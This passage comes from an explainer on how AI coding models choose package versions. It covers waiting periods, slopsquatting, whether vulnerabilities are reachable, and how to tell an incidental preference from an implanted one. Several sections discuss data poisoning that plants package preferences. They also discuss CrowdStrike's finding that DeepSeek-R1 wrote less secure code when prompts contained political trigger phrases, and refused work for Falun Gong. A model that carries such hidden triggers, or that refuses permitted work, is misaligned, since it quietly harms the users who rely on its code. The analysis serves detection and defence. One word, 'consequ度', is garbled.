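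The evidence for waiting is suggestive. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, and says a delay could have kept out most of the malicious releases that disappeared quickly. But the review cannot include attacks that nobody noticed, and GitHub concedes that a delay does little against a backdoor that stays inactive for weeks. Tanaka and colleagues did not measure whether the delay prevented attacks, and they stress that their results do not show that three or seven days is the best choice. If everyone waited, fewer users would notice problems early, although researchers and automatic scanners can examine a release without adopting it.

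The risk of malicious releases is an argument against YUL's exact rule, but not against looking versions up. A similar tool could ask for the newest release that is at least three days old, with an exception for security fixes. This delay would be much shorter than the lag from relying on memory. In PinTrace, the median version lag for GPT-5.4 was about 16 months.

An invented example shows how the possible rules differ. Suppose a library has these four releases:

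| Release | Age | Known problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 14 months | High-severity flaw, fixed in 4.3 |
| 4.6 | 40 days | None |
| 5.0 | 12 days | None, but an old function is gone |
| 5.1 | 6 hours | None so far |

A model writing from memory might choose 4.2, while YUL would require 5.1. PinTrace's criterion, the newest release without a CVE, would also select 5.1, because nobody has had time to report a flaw in it. A rule with a three-day wait gives 5.0, which is a good choice for a new project. A project that still uses the removed function could move to 4.6 today and leave the larger upgrade for later. The rule has an exception because, if 5.1 fixed a serious flaw in 5.0, it would be better not to wait.

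Another option is a tool that checks only for known dangers. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier hook, by Bagmar and Saraf, that blocks Python install commands if the package is misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known to be vulnerable. In its developers' tests, it stopped 10 of 11 attacks. In the example, the hook would reject release 4.2 and accept the other three, so the agent could keep 4.6 for compatibility. It would not protect against a malicious 5.1 in the first hours after release. The safest rule would combine a minimum release age with a vulnerability check and let the agent keep an older release if it states a reason.

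### What package managers check by default

An agent that runs a package manager also gets that program's default checks. By default, npm sends the registry a list of the project's packages to check for known vulnerabilities. It also blocks packages' installation scripts unless the user has approved them, but the installation continues with a warning. It has no waiting period for new releases unless the user sets one.

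Setting a waiting period for new releases can delay security fixes. If a patched version is too new, npm's repair command keeps the vulnerable version and reports an error. The user then has to add the package to a list of exceptions or shorten the waiting period.

The alternative package manager pnpm does have a default waiting period. According to Kochan's *pnpm 11.0*, it ignores releases less than one day old, and its repair command automatically exempts patched versions. But if pnpm still selects a version that is too new, the default mode adds it to the exceptions and continues, according to the release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3*.

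Waiting periods block only releases that are too new, so they don't stop an agent from writing a two-year-old version into a manifest. A vulnerability report can identify that version if it has a published flaw, but the agent or the developer still has to act on the report. In Sharma and colleagues' runs without YUL, neither Claude Code nor OpenCode reliably stopped stale versions by itself. Dependabot can propose an upgrade once the developer uploads the project to GitHub, but by then the agent has usually built and run the program with the old version.

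## When a preference is a lack of competence and when it is a security concern

The simplest explanation for most of these defaults is that models are not very good at choosing versions. They have no vulnerability database to check, so they use the versions that appeared most often in their training data. The coding agents that looked up releases before writing a manifest mostly chose current ones, as this explanation predicts.

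### The case for plain incompetence

The best argument that these preferences reflect a lack of competence is that models from competing developers make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that at least nine of the ten models chose each of the five most common vulnerable versions in PinTrace, which include `requests` 2.31.0. The models come from eight developers, who are very unlikely to have agreed to favor an old release of a web library.

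Nobody gains when a model chooses an outdated version of `requests`. The library's maintainers earn nothing from it, and the model's developer loses customers if the generated code does not install.

The errors also become less common as models improve or get better information. Every model in PinTrace had lower exposure when it was given safe versions. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same families and found that the rates of invented packages were 16 to 21 percentage points lower in the larger ones. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of the Python packages it named, and one with 6.7 billion invented 12.6%. The improvement was much smaller for Rust, from 49.1% to 44.8%, and every model in the study invented some packages.

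Wang and colleagues therefore call the problem "a grounding gap, not a safety alignment gap". They attribute it to the models' inability to connect a version number to its vulnerability record, rather than to training that left them with no preference for secure choices.

Most old version numbers in generated code probably do reflect a lack of competence, but the arguments for this are weaker than they seem. Mistakes shared by models from different developers make a secret plan by one developer unlikely, but they don't rule out manipulated public data, since all the developers collect text from much the same websites. The argument that nobody gains from the mistakes doesn't apply to cloud services, where a default sends customers to a particular company. An attacker can also benefit from an error they did nothing to cause.

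If a model changes its choice when given better information, that also doesn't show where its original preference came from. Someone could train a model to prefer a certain package whenever the prompt leaves the choice open, and that model might still accept a different package when the prompt supplies one.

### Unknown, unused or refused

"Incompetence" also covers two different failures. A model may not have learned the better option, or it may have learned it and not use it. It is a separate problem when a model has learned the better option, is asked for it, and still tends to choose the worse one. Three tests can distinguish these cases.

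| | Names the better option when asked directly | Uses it in an ordinary task | Uses it when the prompt names it and asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge | No | Rarely | Usually |
| Knows but does not apply it | Yes | Often not | Usually |
| Leans towards the worse option | Yes | Often not | Often not |

A model lacks the relevant knowledge if it writes `opencv-python==4.8.0` and, when asked, wrongly confirms that PyPI has this release. GPT-4o-mini had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it when it ranked C++ first for a trading platform and then wrote Python. The same is true of the agents that recognised their own memory errors in about 70% of cases, at least in those cases.

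Good examples of a lean are hard to find. In the closest one in the evidence so far, Zhang and colleagues explicitly told models to keep the user's cloud provider, and the models still replaced it in 10% of answers. But models fail to follow some instructions on any subject, so the 10% could be ordinary error.

An invented example shows how researchers could tell the difference. Suppose a model writes an outdated function in 50 of 100 tasks. In separate conversations, the researchers ask it which function is current, and it answers correctly for 30 of those 50. In the other 20, it seems to lack the knowledge. They then repeat the 30 tasks and tell the model to use the current function. It does so in 26 and writes the outdated one in 4.

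To find out whether those 4 failures show a preference for the old function, the researchers also need to test the opposite request. They could give the model 30 projects that require the old function and ask it to use that one. If it wrongly writes the new function in about 4 of them, it just follows instructions imperfectly. If it never does, it may prefer the old function. Thirty tasks would be too few to settle this, because a 4 to 0 split would occur by chance about one time in nine.

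PinTrace did not ask the models whether a particular release had a CVE, so it cannot tell whether they lacked that knowledge or had it and did not use it. Most of the CVEs were public before the models' cutoffs, so the models could have learned about them, but this does not show that they did. The models show little sign of preferring vulnerable releases, since exposure fell so far once the prompt supplied safe versions.

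### Innocent causes, harmful results

None of these tests measures how dangerous a preference is. A program with a vulnerable dependency is equally easy to attack whether the model chose the version through lack of competence or because someone trained it to. A deliberate preference can also be harmless, for example if a company trains its internal model to use the company's own well-maintained logging library.

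The remedy for a preference depends on its cause. A gap in the model's knowledge calls for a lookup tool or more training, while an implanted preference calls for an investigation, because whoever put it there may have planted others. How urgently a developer needs to act depends on the preference's consequences. Developers who confuse cause with consequ度 may ignore a dangerous default because nobody intended it, or suspect sabotage behind an old but harmless version pin.

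A default choice becomes a security concern if it brings in a published vulnerability that an attacker can reach through the finished program, and the concern is greater if the same flaw ends up in many projects. Even without a published vulnerability, a choice can be dangerous if attackers can predict it and prepare for it, if it changes with the user's identity, or if it benefits a particular party at the user's expense.

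Repetition matters because attackers can reuse exploits. If a thousand developers use the same vulnerable release, one exploit can be enough to attack them all, whereas an attacker may need many if each developer uses a different one. The ten most common vulnerable versions in PinTrace accounted for 26% of the 6,378 cases. Without Django 6.0.1, which the researchers probably filled in themselves, the remaining nine accounted for about a fifth.

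Human developers also tend to choose the same popular releases, and nobody has measured whether models strengthen this tendency. Shared choices help defenders in one way, because they can warn many projects with a single advisory.

### Vulnerabilities that the program never reaches

Most vulnerability counts include flaws that cannot affect the program. A scanner typically compares the installed package versions with a database and reports every match. It does not check whether the program ever runs the faulty part of the package.

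In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran two popular scanners on open-source projects in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby, then read the source code of 16 projects to check each reported vulnerability. They confirmed 9 of 113 reports (8%). In one Ruby project, the scanners reported ten vulnerabilities in the large library `activesupport`, almost all involving attacks over the web, but the project used only a small, unrelated part of the library.

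The sample is small and includes only projects with fewer than 20 reports. The researchers also tested 12 Go projects automatically, which they could do because Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions. Those programs could reach 31 of 121 reported vulnerabilities, or 26%.

*On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) found a similar pattern in a much larger study of 3 million Java packages from the Maven registry. About a third depended directly or indirectly on a vulnerable package, but fewer than 1% had a chain of function calls leading to the vulnerable code. So only about one in thirty of the packages that a simple scanner would flag had such a chain.

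Even a reachable flaw may be impossible to exploit. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of the database program MongoDB, which contains vulnerable code from the Brotli compression library. MongoDB can reach that code, but its default configuration never selects it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) notes more generally that exploitation may also depend on a program's configuration and environment.

These results weaken any claim that about half of the tasks in PinTrace produced programs an attacker could break into, but they do not give a correction factor. All of these projects were existing software, and many of the reported packages were indirect dependencies that the program barely used. A model that writes a short script normally imports a library in order to call it, so the script may reach the library's flaws more often.

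Old versions also tend to have several flaws, and a program is vulnerable if even one of them affects it. If each flaw had an 8% chance of affecting the program, independently of the others, a release with four flaws would have a 28% chance of making it vulnerable (1 − 0.92⁴). Independence is unrealistic for flaws in the same package, so this is only a rough illustration.

Automatic reachability checks can also miss flaws that a program can reach. A check builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and looks for a path from the start of the program to the flaw. Python makes this difficult because programs often pass functions and classes around as values, and the software that builds the graph misses calls made through those values.

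Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, ran two programs to test such maps of reachable code. In asciinema, a tool for recording terminal sessions, the map marked 123 of its own functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In the second program, 19 of 24 functions marked unreachable ran. The reachability check had also dismissed five possible security problems in asciinema, and all five were in code that ran. The researchers chose these programs partly because an earlier, hand-made map disagreed with the automatic one, so the error rates do not apply to Python programs in general.

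Packages that bundle code in another language, as `cryptography` bundles OpenSSL, are also easy to misjudge. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) traced calls from Python into bundled libraries. It found 39 packages whose latest release included a vulnerable library function that the package's Python code could reach. A check limited to the Python code would have missed all 39. For each package, the researchers wrote a small program that called the vulnerable function.

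Whether a developer should upgrade or check if the flaw can be reached depends on how much work the upgrade takes. If a newer release works with the same code, installing it takes less effort than proving that the flaw can't be reached, and the proof may no longer hold after someone adds a feature. If the upgrade means rewriting part of the program, a careful reachability check is worth the time.

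### Package names that attackers can register

An attacker can register a package name that models keep inventing, and a count of CVEs misses this danger because a package that does not exist has no vulnerabilities. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can collect the names that models frequently produce, so they no longer have to guess at misspellings of popular packages.

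*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), the standard measurement of how often models invent package names, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In about 200,000 answers, the models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named. The open DeepSeek model invented 4.8%, which was no longer much worse than the commercial ones.

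It is doubtful whether commercial models improved at all. The best model in the 2024 group, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.6%. Churilov also checked names more carefully than in earlier versions of the paper, which used Spracklen and colleagues' published package lists. Those lists were out of date by then, and the old method also counted some correct import statements as inventions. Under the old method, the rates for the same answers were about 4.6% to 6.1%, close to the 2024 average for commercial models.

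This stagnation and the result that Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 are both evidence against the idea that invented names disappear as models become more capable. Knowing which of several million package names exist may depend more on memory than on general ability. The models had no search tools in this test, and Churilov notes that retrieval could eliminate the problem.

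An attacker cares less about how often models invent package names than about how often they repeat the same ones. If every invented name were different, registering one would catch almost nobody. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented names each appeared in only one model's output. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented names, about 26 mentions each.

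Each model answered each prompt only once, so the figures measure repetition across prompts and models, but not how often a model repeats a name when it gets the same prompt again. An attacker would want to know that too, since a name that appears in every run reaches more developers than one that appears in a tenth of runs.

Not all of the 104 names are available to an attacker. Four belong to a group of npm names that only one organisation can publish under, and PyPI blocks some names as well. PyPI's security team said outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the list.

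So far, few people seem to have tried. Of the 2,282 names, 25 (1.1%) had an owner about six months later. At least one of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. Most of the others looked like ordinary packages, but Churilov did not inspect their contents. Some people also register such names to keep attackers away.

The list of names that all the models shared was public by mistake from April until November 2026, which allowed a further test. People registered the published names no more often than comparable unpublished ones (0 of 87 against 2 of 101). This is mildly reassuring, but with so few names the study could reliably have detected only a rise in the registration rate to about one in ten or more.

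The models also suggested at least 23 names under which attackers had published malware. The registries had removed those packages, so the names no longer led to malicious code, but the overlap shows that models and attackers can arrive at the same names.

Slopsquatting is the clearest case of an innocent error with a harmful result. No one has to tamper with the model or its training data, and the model's developer gains nothing from the error. The attacker only has to predict a package name that the model will invent, then register it. Registering the name also defeats the simplest defence, which is to check that the package exists. A better tool would also check the package's age, its number of users and any reports of malware.

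### Code that changes with the customer

A model could also write worse code for some people than for others. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, for this and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added phrases about the customer that were irrelevant to the code, for example that the customer was a financial institution based in Taiwan. They tested 121 combinations of phrases, including one with no phrases, and collected five answers for each task and combination, or 30,250 answers per model.

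Another language model graded the security of each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Without any added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%.

The company reported that references to Tibet, the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led DeepSeek-R1 to write significantly less secure code. The model also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. The researchers ran the downloadable model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

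The evidence is convincing for the refusals but weaker for insecure code. The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers. If the baseline does too, chance alone would produce a gap of this size in one or two of the 120 combinations. The prompt also mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet, so a fairer baseline would be the same system with no location. However, the harmful phrases were the politically sensitive ones and not a random mixture, which is evidence for a real effect.

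The grading could also have introduced a bias. A human checked 85 answers, fewer than one per combination, and found that the grading model had identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them. That sample is too small to show whether the model graded code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain groups with something negative, which then affected its code. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model for a narrow purpose changes its behaviour in unrelated tasks.

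If this explanation is correct, the political training was deliberate but the insecure code is an incidental bias, because nobody intended it. A Tibetan organisation would still get worse code than others without knowing it, and an opponent who knew about the pattern could look for weaknesses in the organisation's software.

A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed the pattern more strongly. This suggests that a bias can pass from one model to another through generated text. CrowdStrike also tested Western models but published only their baseline rates. Those models' results with the political phrases would show whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller model.

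### Telling an incidental bias from an implanted one

If models often write old or insecure code anyway, a reviewer who finds one more example has no reason to suspect that someone planted the preference. A planted preference would be hardest to notice if it matched a mistake that models already make. Sun and colleagues note that attackers could exploit the copying behaviour they observed in coding agents through data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful examples, though they did not test this.

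Probability theory shows why a common mistake is such weak evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(choice | implanted) / P(choice | incidental)

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, a figure invented for this example, that a model's preference was implanted rather than incidental, and expects a model with an implanted preference to pick a certain release 95% of the time. In PinTrace, 73% of the version comments for the web library `djangorestframework` named release 3.14.0. If ordinary models pick the release that often, seeing a model pick it multiplies the odds by about 1.3 (95/73), which raises them only to about 1 to 770. If ordinary models pick it 2% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 47.5 and rise to about 1 to 21. In this example, even the unusual choice probably has an innocent cause.

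An investigator needs comparisons to find the cause of a preference, because asking the same model a thousand more times would only measure the preference more precisely.

The easiest first step is to check whether other models have the same preference. Catal and colleagues used unaffiliated models as controls for provider preference, and the same method works for any library or version. A preference that only one model has deserves a closer look, though it may be innocent, since developers use different data and training methods. A preference shared by every model may not be innocent either, because it could come from manipulated public text or from one model's answers in the training data of the others, as with DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller model.

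The investigator can also compare the model's choices with the training data. If 56% of the files that mention a library use the same release, a model can be expected to pick that release often. A preference for a release that is rare in the data needs another explanation. This test works only for models with open training data, and it can raise false alarms, because a low temperature or post-training can turn a modest lead in the data into a large one in the model's choices. It also misses poisoning that adds many files, since the preference would then match the data.

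A third comparison keeps the task the same and changes a detail that should not matter, such as the customer's name or country. Incidental biases also vary with the prompt, but usually with details connected to the code. For instance, models used Java more often when a task description came from Java code. It is harder to explain why a library version would depend on the customer's name.

A preference that depends on such a trigger still does not prove intent, as CrowdStrike's explanation for DeepSeek-R1 shows. Investigators may also never think to test an unusual phrase, so failing to find a trigger does not rule one out.

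The case that a preference was implanted is strongest when other models don't share it, the training data doesn't explain it, it appears only for certain users, and someone benefits from it. Even then, showing how it arose would require the developer's records or a retraining experiment.

A developer can find a vulnerable version by looking it up in a vulnerability database, and can replace it without knowing why the model chose it. The reason matters more when the preferred package has no known flaw. An unintended preference for a sound package may never cause trouble, but someone who deliberately steered a model towards a package they control could add malicious code in a later release.
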